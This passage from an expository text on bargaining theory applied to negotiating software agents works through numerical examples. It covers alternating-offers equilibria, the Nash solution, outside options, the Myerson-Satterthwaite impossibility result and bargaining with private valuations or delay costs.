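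The formula is much more reliable when a round of delay reduces the value of the deal by a large amount compared with the smallest unit. Van Damme and colleagues find that if both agents have the discount factor δ and the smallest unit is g, the first proposer's best and worst equilibrium payoffs generally differ by less than g/(1 − δ). With offers in cents, this limit is 10 cents at a discount factor of 0.9, $1 at 0.99 and $100 at 0.9999. The last figure is more than the whole surplus in the computing example. A designer who wants a predictable result can therefore allow smaller price steps or make each rejection shrink the deal by a larger share. Speeding up the exchange of offers makes the result less predictable.

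### Payoffs during the talks

So far the agents have received nothing until they agree. In practice, two companies may keep trading under an old contract while they negotiate a new one, and each can make that period better or worse for the other. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* analyses such talks by having the agents play a separate game in every round that ends without an agreement. It finds that sufficiently patient agents can have many equilibria, some with delay, even if offers are perfectly divisible and both agents have complete information. The length of the delay depends on the payoffs in the separate game, not on the discount factor. Some versions have a single equilibrium with immediate agreement, so a designer would need to examine what the programs can do to each other while the talks continue.

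### Three agents

Rubinstein's result does not extend to groups of three or more agents, however finely they can divide the surplus. Binmore and colleagues present an example from Avner Shaked in which three agents take turns to propose a division. The other two respond one after the other, and if either rejects the proposal, the next agent makes one a round later. If all three share a discount factor of at least 0.5, they can agree immediately on any division in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

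For example, the agents can sustain a division in which agent 1 gets nothing, even though it proposes first, and the others get half each. Suppose agent 1 instead asks for 0.2 and offers the others 0.4 each. All three then expect agent 2 to receive the whole surplus in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 0.9 to agent 2, so it refuses the 0.4 and then proposes to keep everything. The others accept because they expect the same proposal in every later round and would gain nothing by refusing. Agent 1 gets nothing, just as it would have without deviating.

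This method can always stop a greedy proposer. If the proposer asks for any share, the other two must split less than the whole surplus, so at least one of them gets less than half. That agent will refuse if it is promised the whole surplus one round later. Ray gives a similar construction for n agents, which requires a discount factor above 1/(n − 1). A discount factor of 0.34 is enough for four agents, but two agents would need one above 1, which is impossible, so Rubinstein's two-agent result still holds.

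One way to restore a single prediction is to consider only stationary strategies, under which an agent makes the same proposal in each of its turns and ignores the history of the talks. In Shaked's game, the three shares are then in the proportions 1 : δ : δ². With a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.369. This figure depends on who proposes next. Ray's formulas give the first proposer 0.357 if the first agent to reject an offer makes the next one, and 0.4 if chance selects each proposer. All three versions approach an equal division as the agents become more patient.

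Vartiainen notes that theorists can justify stationary strategies by their simplicity. Binmore and colleagues are less willing to assume them, because the assumption also restricts what agents believe. If an agent was supposed to offer an equal split but has demanded 60 percent every time, its opponents must still expect an equal split next time. A program that learns from its opponent's behaviour would not reason this way.

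Changing the protocol avoids the need for such an assumption. Krishna and Serrano (1996), in *Multilateral Bargaining*, extend Rubinstein's game to any number of agents. As Vartiainen explains, their rules let an agent that accepts an offer leave with its share while the others continue to bargain. Once all but two have left, the remaining agents play Rubinstein's original game, which has a single equilibrium. Working back from there shows that the game with more agents also has a single equilibrium. The exit rule also removes the threat in Shaked's example, because the other agents can no longer take back a share that an agent has accepted.

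## Why both models lead to the Nash solution, and when they differ

Zeuthen's agents concede because the talks might fail, and Rubinstein's agents settle because they prefer to agree sooner. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) analysed alternating offers under each of these pressures. In one version the agents are impatient, and in the other they don't mind waiting but any refusal might end the talks. Each version has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, whose outcome approaches a Nash solution as the pressure becomes very small. The utilities and disagreement outcome used in that solution depend on the kind of pressure, so the two models can give different answers.

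### Alternating offers with a risk of breakdown

The breakdown version changes one rule of Rubinstein's game. After each refusal, the talks end with probability p, for a reason neither agent controls. If they end, the agents get breakdown payoffs b₁ and b₂. Otherwise, the agent that refused makes the next offer.

Let x be the deal that agent 1 proposes in equilibrium and y the deal that agent 2 proposes. As in the original game, each proposer leaves the other agent indifferent between accepting and refusing:

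- u₁(y) = (1 − p) × u₁(x) + p × b₁
- u₂(x) = (1 − p) × u₂(y) + p × b₂

Subtracting the breakdown payoffs turns these into statements about gains:

- u₁(y) − b₁ = (1 − p) × (u₁(x) − b₁)
- u₂(x) − b₂ = (1 − p) × (u₂(y) − b₂)

Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, uses these two lines to show that both offers have the same Nash product. Multiplying the second line by agent 1's gain from x, and then using the first line, gives:

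(u₁(x) − b₁)(u₂(x) − b₂) = (1 − p)(u₁(x) − b₁)(u₂(y) − b₂) = (u₁(y) − b₁)(u₂(y) − b₂)

The rest of the proof assumes that the set of possible utilities is convex, which gives the Nash product a single peak along the efficient deals. Since x and y are different deals with the same product, they must be on opposite sides of this peak, which is the Nash solution. The gap between the offers closes as p approaches zero, because the first condition makes u₁(x) − u₁(y) equal to p × (u₁(x) − b₁), and the second gives the corresponding equation for agent 2. Both offers therefore converge to the Nash solution.

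In the ten-unit example, suppose the units are perfectly divisible, a breakdown gives both agents zero, and p is 0.1. If A asks for x units and B offers A y units, the conditions are y = 0.9x and √(10 − x) = 0.9 × √(10 − y). Squaring the second condition and substituting 0.9x for y gives 10 − x = 8.1 − 0.729x, so x = 1.9/0.271, or about 7.01. B offers A 0.9 times as much, about 6.31.

| Probability of breakdown | A asks for | B offers A | Nash product of both offers |
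|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.57 | 4.29 | 10.24 |
| 0.2 | 7.38 | 5.90 | 11.95 |
| 0.1 | 7.01 | 6.31 | 12.12 |
| 0.01 | 6.70 | 6.63 | 12.17 |
| Approaching 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 12.17 |

A's 7 units under Zeuthen's rule and the 7.01 it gets here are close only by coincidence. Zeuthen's agents stopped at 7 because they could not split a unit. The 7.01 includes an advantage from making the first offer, and A would get only 6.31 if B went first. With divisible units and very small concessions, Zeuthen's rule also leads to 6.67.

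When breakdown payoffs are zero, the two indifference conditions in Rubinstein's model are Z₁ = p and Z₂ = p, so each agent's Zeuthen ratio equals the probability of breakdown. A would lose 0.70 of a utility of 7.01 by accepting B's offer instead of getting its own, and B would lose 0.19 of a utility of 1.92 by accepting A's. Both ratios are 0.1, the same as p. Zeuthen's agents compare their ratios with each other, but his theory doesn't fix the actual risk of conflict. In Rubinstein's model the protocol fixes that risk, and each agent proposes the deal at which its opponent can just tolerate it.

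If the agents must divide the ten units in whole numbers, Zeuthen's rule still selects 7, but alternating offers may not give a single answer. When p is below about 0.05, all nine splits are equilibrium outcomes, because either agent would rather risk a breakdown than give up a whole unit. Making p even smaller does not rule out any of them.

### Harsanyi's compressed model

Zeuthen's process can take many rounds. Harsanyi's "compressed Zeuthen model" of 1977 reduces it to two stages. The agents first make demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, the talks end in agreement. If they are not, each agent chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to concede or hold out. An agent that concedes gets what its opponent offered, even if the opponent concedes too. If both hold out, they get nothing.

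Suppose A asks for 8 of the 10 units and B offers A 6, as in the fourth round of Zeuthen's process. Each cell lists A's utility, then B's.

| | B concedes | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **A concedes** | 6, 1.41 | 6, 2 |
| **A holds out** | 8, 1.41 | 0, 0 |

This second stage has three Nash equilibria. In one, A concedes and B holds out, and in another they do the reverse. The third is the gamble from Harsanyi's 1956 derivation, in which A holds out with probability 0.29 and B with probability 0.25. In this third equilibrium, the talks fail about 7 percent of the time, and each agent's expected payoff is no more than it would get by conceding.

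Subgame perfection doesn't rule out any of these equilibria, since none involves an empty threat. Harsanyi therefore added Zeuthen's principle that the agent less willing to risk conflict concedes. He defended it with several principles of rationality that Binmore and colleagues call "semi-cooperative" in their 1989 survey. In the example, A's ratio is 0.25 and B's is 0.29, so A concedes. This equilibrium has a Nash product of 12, compared with 11.31 if B concedes and 8.49 if both choose at random.

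The survey's working-paper version has the inequality reversed. It defines each agent's ratio as its gain if the other concedes divided by its loss if they disagree, and has the agent with the higher ratio concede. With gains and losses measured from the opponent's offer, the ratios are 2/6 = 0.33 for A and 0.59/1.41 = 0.41 for B, so B would concede and the agents would end up with the lower product. The survey states in the next sentence that the principle selects the largest product, so the inequality is evidently a misprint.

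Once both agents expect this principle to settle any conflict, both propose the Nash solution at the start because neither can do better. If A asks for 7 units, B gains nothing by offering less, because every other whole-unit split has a lower product and B would have to concede. B can secure its 3 units in the same way. Binmore and colleagues find that Harsanyi's full model, where the agents make a series of small concessions, is strategically very similar and has the same result.

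The breakdown model reaches the Nash solution without Zeuthen's principle. Its agents never have to choose at the same time, and subgame perfection alone determines what they do. This makes it a stronger justification for the Nash solution, at least when agents actually take turns.

### Demands that agents cannot withdraw

Harsanyi's first stage resembles a game that Nash published in 1953. Two agents make binding demands at the same time, and each gets its demand if the two are compatible. Otherwise both get the disagreement outcome. Every efficient deal that is at least as good as disagreement for both agents is an equilibrium of this game, so binding demands alone don't determine the split.

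Nash's remedy was to make the agents slightly unsure how much there is to divide. Suppose the buyer in the computing example demands $40 of the surplus and the seller $20, and an extra dollar on either demand raises the chance of failure by the same small amount. The buyer risks $40 for that dollar and the seller only $20, so the seller has more reason to increase its demand. The incentives balance when each demands $30. Binmore and colleagues sketch the general proof that, as the uncertainty disappears, equilibria with a positive probability of agreement converge to the Nash solution.

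Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, builds a model on the same incentive, in which two agents each choose how tough to be. Being tougher brings a larger share but raises the risk of breakdown. The agent with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough. In equilibrium, equally risk-averse agents split the surplus equally.

Talks sometimes fail in Rasmusen's model, unlike in the breakdown version of Rubinstein's game. Suppose the agents choose toughness levels t₁ and t₂, the chance of breakdown is (t₁ + t₂)/12, and shares are proportional to toughness. Each agent then chooses a level of 3, and half of all talks fail. Other breakdown functions can make failure arbitrarily rare without changing the equal split. In Rubinstein's game, a proposer can ask for more without risk up to the point where the other agent would refuse, so it asks for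 the most that agent will accept.

### Unequal impatience

When delay provides the pressure, the agents can differ in how strongly they feel it. Suppose that agent i discounts at a continuous rate rᵢ, a round lasts for a time Δ, and perpetual disagreement gives both agents zero. Taking logarithms of Rubinstein's indifference conditions and dividing by the discount rates gives:

(ln u₁(x) − ln u₁(y)) / r₁ = Δ = (ln u₂(y) − ln u₂(x)) / r₂

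The two offers therefore have the same value of u₁^(1/r₁) × u₂^(1/r₂). As rounds get shorter, the offers converge to the deal that maximises this weighted product, by the same argument as before. Game theorists call this deal an asymmetric Nash solution.

The weights are the ones in Bishop's model of strikes because the left and right sides of the equation are his formulas for the longest strike each party would endure to get its full demand. In Rubinstein's equilibrium, this longest strike lasts exactly one round for both parties.

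Zeuthen's original ratio does not depend on patience, so the two models give different results when one agent is more patient than the other. Suppose the buyer and seller of computing time have daily discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8. Zeuthen's rule leads to a price of $70 and an equal split of the $60 surplus. Alternating offers with very short rounds lead to a price of about $59.24, which gives the buyer $40.76 of the surplus.

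Attitudes to risk affect the split when the talks might break down, but not when delay is the only pressure, because then neither agent has to gamble. In the ten-unit example, B's square-root utility represents its aversion to gambles, which reduces its share when there is a risk of breakdown. Now suppose delay is the only pressure, and A and B would each give up 10 percent of any share to avoid a day's delay. With short rounds, they receive 5 units each, however much B dislikes risk. A designer who put B's risk-averse utility function into the delay model would wrongly predict that A gets 6.67 units.

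Binmore and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the weights. An agent might value a share s after t days at s × 0.9ᵗ. It would make the same choices between shares and dates if it used the square root of that value instead. The second description has half the discount rate, and so twice the weight, but a different utility function. These two changes cancel, so the predicted split is the same. The weight therefore measures bargaining power only relative to a particular utility function.

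### Where to put the disagreement outcome

Talks can fail because they go on forever, something interrupts them, or an agent walks out. The agents' payoffs may depend on which of these happens, so a designer using the Nash solution has to decide which payoffs to subtract from the agents' utilities for a deal.

Binmore and colleagues give a rule for short rounds when both delay and breakdown matter. Each agent's disagreement utility is what it would expect if the agents never agreed and simply waited for an interruption. If interruptions arrive at a rate λ and leave agent i with bᵢ, this is:

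qᵢ = λbᵢ / (λ + rᵢ)

The agents reach the deal that maximises the product of their gains over q₁ and q₂, with exponents of 1/(λ + rᵢ).

Suppose an interruption would leave the buyer of computing time with a substitute worth $20 to it and the seller with nothing. The buyer can't get the substitute by walking out, and both programs discount at a rate of 0.1 a day. If interruptions never happen, the substitute doesn't affect the price, which is $70. If they arrive at a rate of 0.1 a day, the buyer's disagreement utility is $10. The programs split the remaining $50 of surplus equally, so the price is $65. As interruptions become much more frequent, the buyer's disagreement utility approaches the full $20 and the price approaches $60.

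Frequent interruptions also make the exponents more equal, because the shared risk of interruption outweighs any difference in patience. This is close to Nash's original setting. If delay dominates, the disagreement payoffs are what the agents receive while the talks continue. In a wage dispute, Binmore and colleagues use the two sides' incomes during the strike. They note that economists commonly use what workers and employers could get elsewhere instead, which ignores the timing.

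### Outside options

An agent's outside option is what it can get by walking out, and it affects the outcome very differently from a breakdown payoff. A threat to leave is credible only if leaving is better for the agent than staying. An outside option worth less than the agent would get by bargaining therefore has no effect, while a better one guarantees the agent at least the option's value.

For equal discount factors, Binmore and colleagues give the result that Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton published in 1988. The surplus is 1, either agent can leave immediately after refusing an offer, and leaving gives the agents e₁ and e₂. If e₁ + e₂ is below 2δ/(1 + δ), at most one option can exceed the responder's usual share of δ/(1 + δ). Agent 1, which proposes first, then gets:

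- 1/(1 + δ) if neither option exceeds δ/(1 + δ)
- 1 − e₂ if agent 2's option does
- 1 − δ(1 − e₁) if agent 1's option does

Suppose the buyer proposes first and both discount factors are 0.9. Without outside options, the price is $68.42 and the seller gains $28.42. If another customer would pay the seller $65, the seller would gain only $25 by leaving, so the price stays at $68.42. If the other customer would pay $75, the buyer has to match that price. The buyer still gains $25, so it buys the block and the seller doesn't leave.

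If the buyer instead has the good alternative, such as an identical block for $65, its share is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 35/60), or 0.625. It pays $62.50 and gains $37.50, slightly more than the $35 it could gain elsewhere.

Osborne contrasts this with a breakdown payoff, where any increase always raises the agent's equilibrium payoff. If the seller would get its $25 after an accidental breakdown, the programs would split the other $35, and the price would approach $82.50 as p shrinks. If the $25 were an outside option instead, the price would stay near $70 when rounds are short. A program that subtracts its outside option in the Nash product will therefore ask for too much if its opponent knows the program would be worse off leaving.

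These results depend on when an agent can leave. In the standard version, it can leave only after refusing an offer, so its opponent always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Shaked found several equilibria if an agent can instead leave after its opponent refuses an offer. The agent can then call its own offer final, and the other agent believes this in some equilibria but not in others. Binmore and colleagues associate that version with markets where traders make quick deals by telephone. They also find it worrying that Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options in a somewhat different model.

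### What each model assumes

The table compares Zeuthen's rule, used under the monotonic concession protocol, with the two versions of alternating offers. The prices are for the computing example with no outside options. They assume very short rounds in the alternating-offers games, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 where delay matters.

| | Zeuthen's rule | Alternating offers with delay | Alternating offers with breakdown |
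|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to settle | The opponent may refuse to concede | A later deal is worth less | Chance may end the talks after a refusal |
| What binds an agent | Its earlier concessions | Only acceptance | Only acceptance |
| What it must know about its opponent | Utility function | Utility function and discount factor | Utility function and breakdown payoff |
| Course of the talks | Gradual concessions | Immediate agreement | Immediate agreement |
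| Price | $70 | $59.24 | $70 |

The two models differ most in what they assume about commitment. An agent that holds out under the monotonic concession protocol takes a risk it can't undo, whereas Rubinstein's agents can refuse an offer without ending the negotiation. Binmore and colleagues have doubts about binding demands, which favour Rubinstein's assumption when the bargainers are people. With software agents, the protocol can be enforced in code, so either assumption can be made true.

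In 1982, Vincent Crawford extended the compressed model to allow partial commitment, where an agent can back down from its demand but faces a penalty whose size it didn't know when it made the demand. Binmore and colleagues report that talks in this model can end in impasse, and that a larger penalty does not necessarily make an impasse less likely.

A program using Zeuthen's rule can work out one concession at a time from the current proposals, but a program playing the alternating-offers equilibrium has to work out both agents' offers before it makes its first one. It also relies on its opponent to do the same calculation with the same numbers.

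## Bargaining when the other side's valuation or cost of delay is unknown

Programs that belong to rival companies rarely have the same information. The seller's program may not know how much the buyer values the computing time or what each day of delay costs the buyer. Game theorists analyse such bargaining with a method from Harsanyi's work in 1967 and 1968. They assume that each agent's type, which here means its valuation and cost of delay, is drawn at random before the talks start. Each agent learns only its own type, but knows which types its opponent could have and how likely each one is.

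A seller that doesn't know the buyer's valuation can learn about it from the buyer's offers and refusals. Suppose the item for sale is worth either $100 or $60 to the buyer, with equal probability, and the seller asks for $70. A $60 buyer always refuses, and a $100 buyer refuses half of the time in the hope of a lower price. The probability that the buyer has the $100 valuation and refuses is therefore 1/4, and the probability that it has the $60 valuation and refuses is 1/2. After a refusal, the seller should use Bayes' rule to lower the probability it assigns to the $100 valuation from 1/2 to 1/3.

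The seller's best next offer depends on this belief, so an equilibrium has to specify beliefs as well as strategies. In a sequential equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best reply after every history, given what the agent believes at that point, and agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Bayes' rule does not apply after a move that no type makes in equilibrium, so the theorist can choose almost any belief there, which causes much of the difficulty in what follows.

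### Why some worthwhile trades must fail

A seller's program can gain by acting as if its cost were higher than it really is, and a buyer's program by acting as if its valuation were lower, much as the delivery agents gained by hiding letters. Rules that removed this incentive would have to reward honesty, and the rewards can cost more than the trades are worth. Binmore and colleagues explain the problem with a case where each side has only two possible types.

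Suppose the seller's cost is $0 or $50 and the buyer's valuation is $10 or $60, with all four combinations equally likely. Trade would create a gain of $60 in one combination and $10 in two others, but no gain if the cost is $50 and the valuation is $10. The average gain is $20.

Suppose some set of rules led to trade whenever there was a gain. A seller with a cost of $50 would trade half of the time, and would take part only if it received at least $50 on average when it traded. A seller with no cost could copy this behaviour and earn at least half of $50, so the rules must leave it at least $25 if it behaves honestly. A $60 buyer could copy the $10 buyer, which trades half of the time and pays no more than $10 on average when it does. The $60 buyer would gain at least half of $50, so it also needs at least $25. The no-cost seller and the $60 buyer each turn up half of the time, so the rules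 must pay out at least $25 on average, which is more than the average of $20 that trade creates.

The problem disappears if the buyer's possible valuations are $20 and $70, because the average gain rises to $27.50 while the cost of honesty stays at $25. Binmore and colleagues construct prices that make honesty an equilibrium in such cases.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, assume that the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation are independent, that each can lie anywhere in some interval, and that the two intervals overlap. They also assume that both agents care only about their expected gain in money, that either can decline to take part, and that no outsider adds money. They prove that under these conditions no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the agents trade exactly when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's cost.

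Their proof uses the revelation principle to cover every bargaining procedure. Given any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask each agent for its type and then make the moves that type would have made. An agent that gained by lying to the mediator would also have gained by playing differently in the original game, which contradicts equilibrium. The proof therefore needs to consider only procedures in which the agents report their types and honesty is an equilibrium.

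*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives another proof. It uses a scheme in which the buyer pays the seller's declared cost and the seller receives the buyer's declared valuation. Each agent gets the whole gain from trade and has no reason to lie, but an outsider has to pay the difference between the two amounts. The outsider could try to recover this money through entry fees, but no fee can exceed what an agent's least favourable type expects to gain, or that type would stay away. When the intervals overlap, the fees are never enough. If the cost and the valuation are both equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, a seller with a cost of $100 and a buyer with a valuation of $0 expect to gain nothing, so the outsider can't charge any fees and loses the average gain from trade, $16.67.

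The theorem depends on its assumptions. If every possible valuation exceeds every possible cost, the agents can trade at a fixed price in between. This also works if they know each other's valuations and are unsure only about delay costs or discount factors. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that efficient trade is also possible if the agents are sufficiently averse to risk. Ausubel and colleagues report that two co-owners with independent valuations, each spread evenly over the same range, can divide a business efficiently as long as neither owns more than 78.9 percent. A co-owner that may end up either buying or selling has less reason to overstate or understate its valuation.

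### The best procedure in a simple case

Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out how much of the possible gain the agents can obtain. When the cost and the valuation are each spread evenly from $0 to $100, under the best procedure the agents trade only if the valuation exceeds the cost by at least $25. The average gain is then $14.06, or 84 percent of the possible $16.67.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already found a simple game with this result. The agents name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, the offers are:

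- Seller with cost s: ask = ⅔s + $25
- Buyer with valuation b: bid = ⅔b + $8.33

The seller's formula is a best reply to the buyer's bids, which are spread evenly from $8.33 to $75. If the seller raises its ask p by a dollar, it gets 50 cents more from every bid that is still high enough, and these bids cover a range of 75 − p. But it loses a profit of p − s on the bids that are now just too low. The gain and loss balance when (75 − p)/2 = p − s, which gives p = ⅔s + 25. The buyer's formula follows in the same way.

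If the seller's cost is $40 and the buyer's valuation is $100, the seller asks $51.67, the buyer bids $75, and the price is $63.33. If the buyer's valuation is only $60, the bid falls to $48.33, below the seller's ask, and there is no trade, even though both would gain from any price between $40 and $60.

A much cruder procedure does nearly as well here. If an outsider fixes the price at $50 and the agents trade only when both agree, they obtain 75 percent of the possible gain and neither has reason to misrepresent its type. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows more generally that private information need not destroy more than half of the possible gain when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median valuation.

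Chatterjee and Samuelson's game also requires the agents to stop after one attempt. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that in 7 out of 32 cases, the two offers reveal a gain of less than $25 that the rules forbid the agents to take. Both agents would then like to reopen the talks, but if they had expected a second chance, they would have made different offers. A marketplace can enforce the rule in code, but two programs that negotiate directly may have no way to commit to stopping after one attempt.

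### A seller that keeps lowering its price

Suppose a seller with no costs faces a buyer who values a good at $3 or $1, with equal probability. Only the seller makes offers, and both agents have a discount factor of 0.9. If the seller could commit to a price of $3, it would sell half the time and earn $1.50 on average.

Without commitment, the $3 buyer has no reason to accept that price. If a $3 buyer always accepted it, the seller would infer from a refusal that the buyer was the $1 type and would ask $1 in the next round. The $3 buyer would therefore do better to refuse and wait for that offer, gaining $2 a round later, which is worth $1.80 now.

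The seller can therefore charge the $3 buyer only a small premium for buying at once. That buyer accepts a price p if 3 − p is at least 0.9 × (3 − 1), so p can be at most $1.20. In equilibrium the seller asks $1.20, then $1 if the buyer refuses. This earns the seller 0.5 × 1.20 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = $1.05 on average, only 5 cents more than asking $1 immediately.

Adding another step would not help the seller. It could start at $1.38, which the $3 buyer likes as much as $1.20 a round later. But that buyer would accept only half the time. If it accepted more often, a refusal would make the seller so sure it faced the $1 buyer that it would skip $1.20 and ask $1. The $3 buyer would then prefer to wait. With this longer sequence, the seller earns only $1.02.

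The seller does worse as the agents become more patient:

| Discount factor | First price | Second price | Seller's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.25 |
| 0.9 | $1.20 | $1.00 | $1.05 |
| 0.99 | $1.02 | $1.00 | $1.005 |

Faster offers have the same effect as greater patience, because they shorten the wait for the next price cut. In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase argued that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose its market power because consumers who expect prices to fall soon will wait, which forces the monopolist to start with a price close to the lowest valuation. In the bargaining version of this Coase conjecture, the seller faces a single buyer with many possible valuations instead of many consumers. As the time between offers shrinks, the opening price approaches the lowest possible valuation and the delay before agreement disappears.

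Even a very optimistic seller faces this problem. If there is a 90 percent chance that the buyer is the $3 type, a fixed price of $3 would earn the seller $2.70 on average. The formulas of Ausubel and colleagues imply that a seller who cannot commit to a fixed price makes at most six offers, however patient the agents are. With a discount factor of 0.99, its first price is only about $1.10.

The conjecture requires the two agents to be about equally patient, since a seller that is much more patient than the buyer regains some of its power. It also requires the buyer's lowest possible valuation to exceed the seller's cost, so that both agents know there is a gain from trade. Economists call this the gap case. Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson proved that the conjecture then holds in every sequential equilibrium of the game in which only the seller makes offers. Without a gap,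 it fails in some equilibria.

It can also fail when the private information concerns quality. Suppose the seller of a used computer knows whether it is good or poor, and the buyer makes all the offers. A poor computer is worth nothing to the seller and $1 to the buyer, while a good one is worth $4 to the seller and $5 to the buyer. If both are equally likely, the computer is worth $3 to the buyer on average, and the owner of a good computer won't sell for that.

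Raymond Deneckere and Meng-Yu Liang's analysis of such cases implies that, with very short rounds, two thirds of the owners of poor computers sell at once for 25 cents. The other third and the owners of good computers wait until the value of a deal has fallen to one sixteenth of its initial value, and then sell for $4. The wait must be this long so that $4 later is worth no more to the owner of a poor computer than 25 cents now.

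### When the informed buyer also makes offers

In the seller-offer game, the buyer can reveal information only by accepting or refusing. If the agents take turns making offers, the buyer can also try to signal a low valuation by making a low offer, though a $3 buyer can make the same offer. The outcome then depends heavily on how the seller interprets an unexpected offer. If the seller would take any unexpected offer as proof that the buyer is the $3 type, the buyer has a strong reason to keep to the expected offers, whatever they are, so a wide range of equilibria is possible.

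Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere proposed a way to choose among them. They assume that a buyer with a low valuation is far more likely to make a mistake than one with a high valuation. After an unexpected move, the seller therefore believes that it faces the $1 buyer, unless the $3 buyer would do as well by making that move as it does in equilibrium. With two types of buyer, this almost always leaves a single outcome.

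If the seller moves first in the example with a discount factor of 0.9, the talks go as follows:

1. The seller asks about $1.16. The $3 buyer accepts half of the time.
2. If the buyer has refused, it makes an offer that it knows the seller will reject.
3. The seller asks about $0.73. The $3 buyer accepts if it has not already done so.
4. The $1 buyer offers about $0.47, and the seller accepts.

The final price is what a buyer would offer in Rubinstein's game if the seller knew that the buyer valued the good at $1. In the second round, the $3 buyer makes an offer that the seller will certainly reject, because a serious offer would reveal its valuation and the buyer would then have to pay about $1.42. By waiting, it can get the good for $0.73 a round later.

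Ausubel and colleagues compare this to a suspect's right to remain silent. They report a similar result when the buyer's valuation is spread evenly from zero upwards. Under certain restrictions on the equilibrium, the buyer never makes a serious offer if the discount factor is above about 0.84.

The table compares this outcome with other arrangements, with all amounts averaged over the two types and discounted to the first round.

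| Who makes the offers | Prices | Seller's earnings | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, with commitment | $3 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Seller, without commitment | $1.20, then $1 | $1.05 | $1.95 |
| Both in turn | $1.16, $0.73, then $0.47 | $0.61 | $1.72 |
| Buyer | $0 | $0 | $2.00 |

Letting the buyer make every second offer helps the buyer but makes bargaining less efficient, since trade takes longer. Ausubel and colleagues point out that this contradicts the traditional view that bargaining becomes more efficient as the informed side gains power. When the buyer makes all the offers, it has nothing to signal, so it offers to cover the seller's cost and the seller accepts at once.

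These calculations are manageable because there are only two types. An, Gatti and Lesser developed an algorithm that finds a sequential equilibrium for software agents when one agent's reservation value has two possible levels and the talks have a fixed last round.

### Private costs of delay

An agent may also not know how patient the other side is. In *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, Rubinstein (1985) analysed alternating offers in which one player does not know which of two types the other is. Binmore and colleagues explain his results using fixed costs of delay, and their version fits the computing example. The seller and buyer know that there is $60 of surplus to divide. Each round of delay costs the seller $2, and costs the buyer $1 if the buyer is strong or $6 if the buyer is weak. The seller proposes first and doesn't know which type it faces.

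If the seller knew the buyer was weak, it would charge $100 and take the whole surplus, while if it knew the buyer was strong, the price would be only $41. But when the seller is unsure, there can be many equilibria.

In a pooling equilibrium, both types of buyer behave the same way. If the probability of a weak buyer is at most 1/2, any price from $42 to $99 can be the outcome. Suppose the price is $70. If the buyer refuses it, the seller concludes that the buyer is weak, so the seller will accept nothing below $98 in the next round. Even a strong buyer would then gain only $1 after paying for the delay, compared with $30 if it accepts $70.

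The seller also has no reason to ask for more than $70 unless it is more than 50 percent sure that the buyer is weak. Asking for $70 gives it a certain gain of $30. If it asks for more, a weak buyer would pay up to $74, for a gain of $34, but a strong one would refuse and offer $68, for a gain of $26 after the cost of a round's delay.

In a separating equilibrium, the two types behave differently. If the probability of a weak buyer is between 3/8 and 1/2, the seller can ask $70 knowing that only a weak buyer will accept. A strong buyer refuses and offers $64 a round later, which the seller accepts. A weak buyer would gain nothing by copying this, because the extra round would cost it the $6 it saved on the price. The round costs a strong buyer only $1, so waiting credibly signals that the buyer is strong.

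Binmore and colleagues call the seller's beliefs in the pooling equilibrium optimistic, because the seller treats any deviation by the buyer as a sign of weakness. Such beliefs can also sustain long delays. Suppose both programs demand the whole surplus for six rounds and then agree on $60. Neither can profitably settle sooner, because breaking the pattern switches them to a pooling equilibrium with a price of $42 if the seller deviates or $99 if the buyer does.

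By the time they agree, the seller has lost $12 and a weak buyer has lost $36, wasting $48 of the $60 surplus. The seller still gains $8, compared with $2 if it had conceded at the start, and a weak buyer gains $4, whereas conceding early would have left it with a loss. Shortening the rounds does not eliminate the total delay, because each round costs less but the programs can wait through more of them.

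Rubinstein's remedy is to restrict what the seller can infer from a refusal. If the buyer refuses a price and makes an offer that would benefit only a strong buyer, the seller must conclude that the buyer is strong. If the offer would benefit both types, the seller cannot become more confident that the buyer is strong. These restrictions remove the threat behind most of the equilibria and leave the following outcomes:

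| Probability that the buyer is weak | Price for a weak buyer | Price for a strong buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3/8 | $41 | $41 |
| Between 3/8 and 1/2 | $46 | $40, one round later |
| Above 1/2 | $100 | $94, one round later |

A small change in the seller's estimate can shift almost the whole surplus. If the estimated probability that the buyer is weak rises from 49 to 51 percent, the price for a weak buyer jumps from $46 to $100. A program that estimates this probability from a few past negotiations could easily place it on the wrong side of the threshold between these prices.

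Other restrictions that look reasonable give different results. Bikhchandani (1992) also excluded optimistic beliefs from this model, but in a different way. *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015) reports that Bikhchandani's conditions rule out all of Rubinstein's solutions and can produce delay. Binmore and colleagues thought it premature to recommend any of these restrictions for general use, because game theory has no firm principle for choosing among them.

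### Whether private information explains long delays

Gul and Sonnenschein (1988), in *On Delay in Bargaining with One-Sided Uncertainty*, analysed alternating offers between a seller and a buyer with a private valuation. They found that, for any length of time, however short, the probability that the talks last longer becomes negligible once the time between offers is short enough. They argued that private information, at least in the standard models, therefore does not explain why real negotiations take so long, though many economists had hoped it would.

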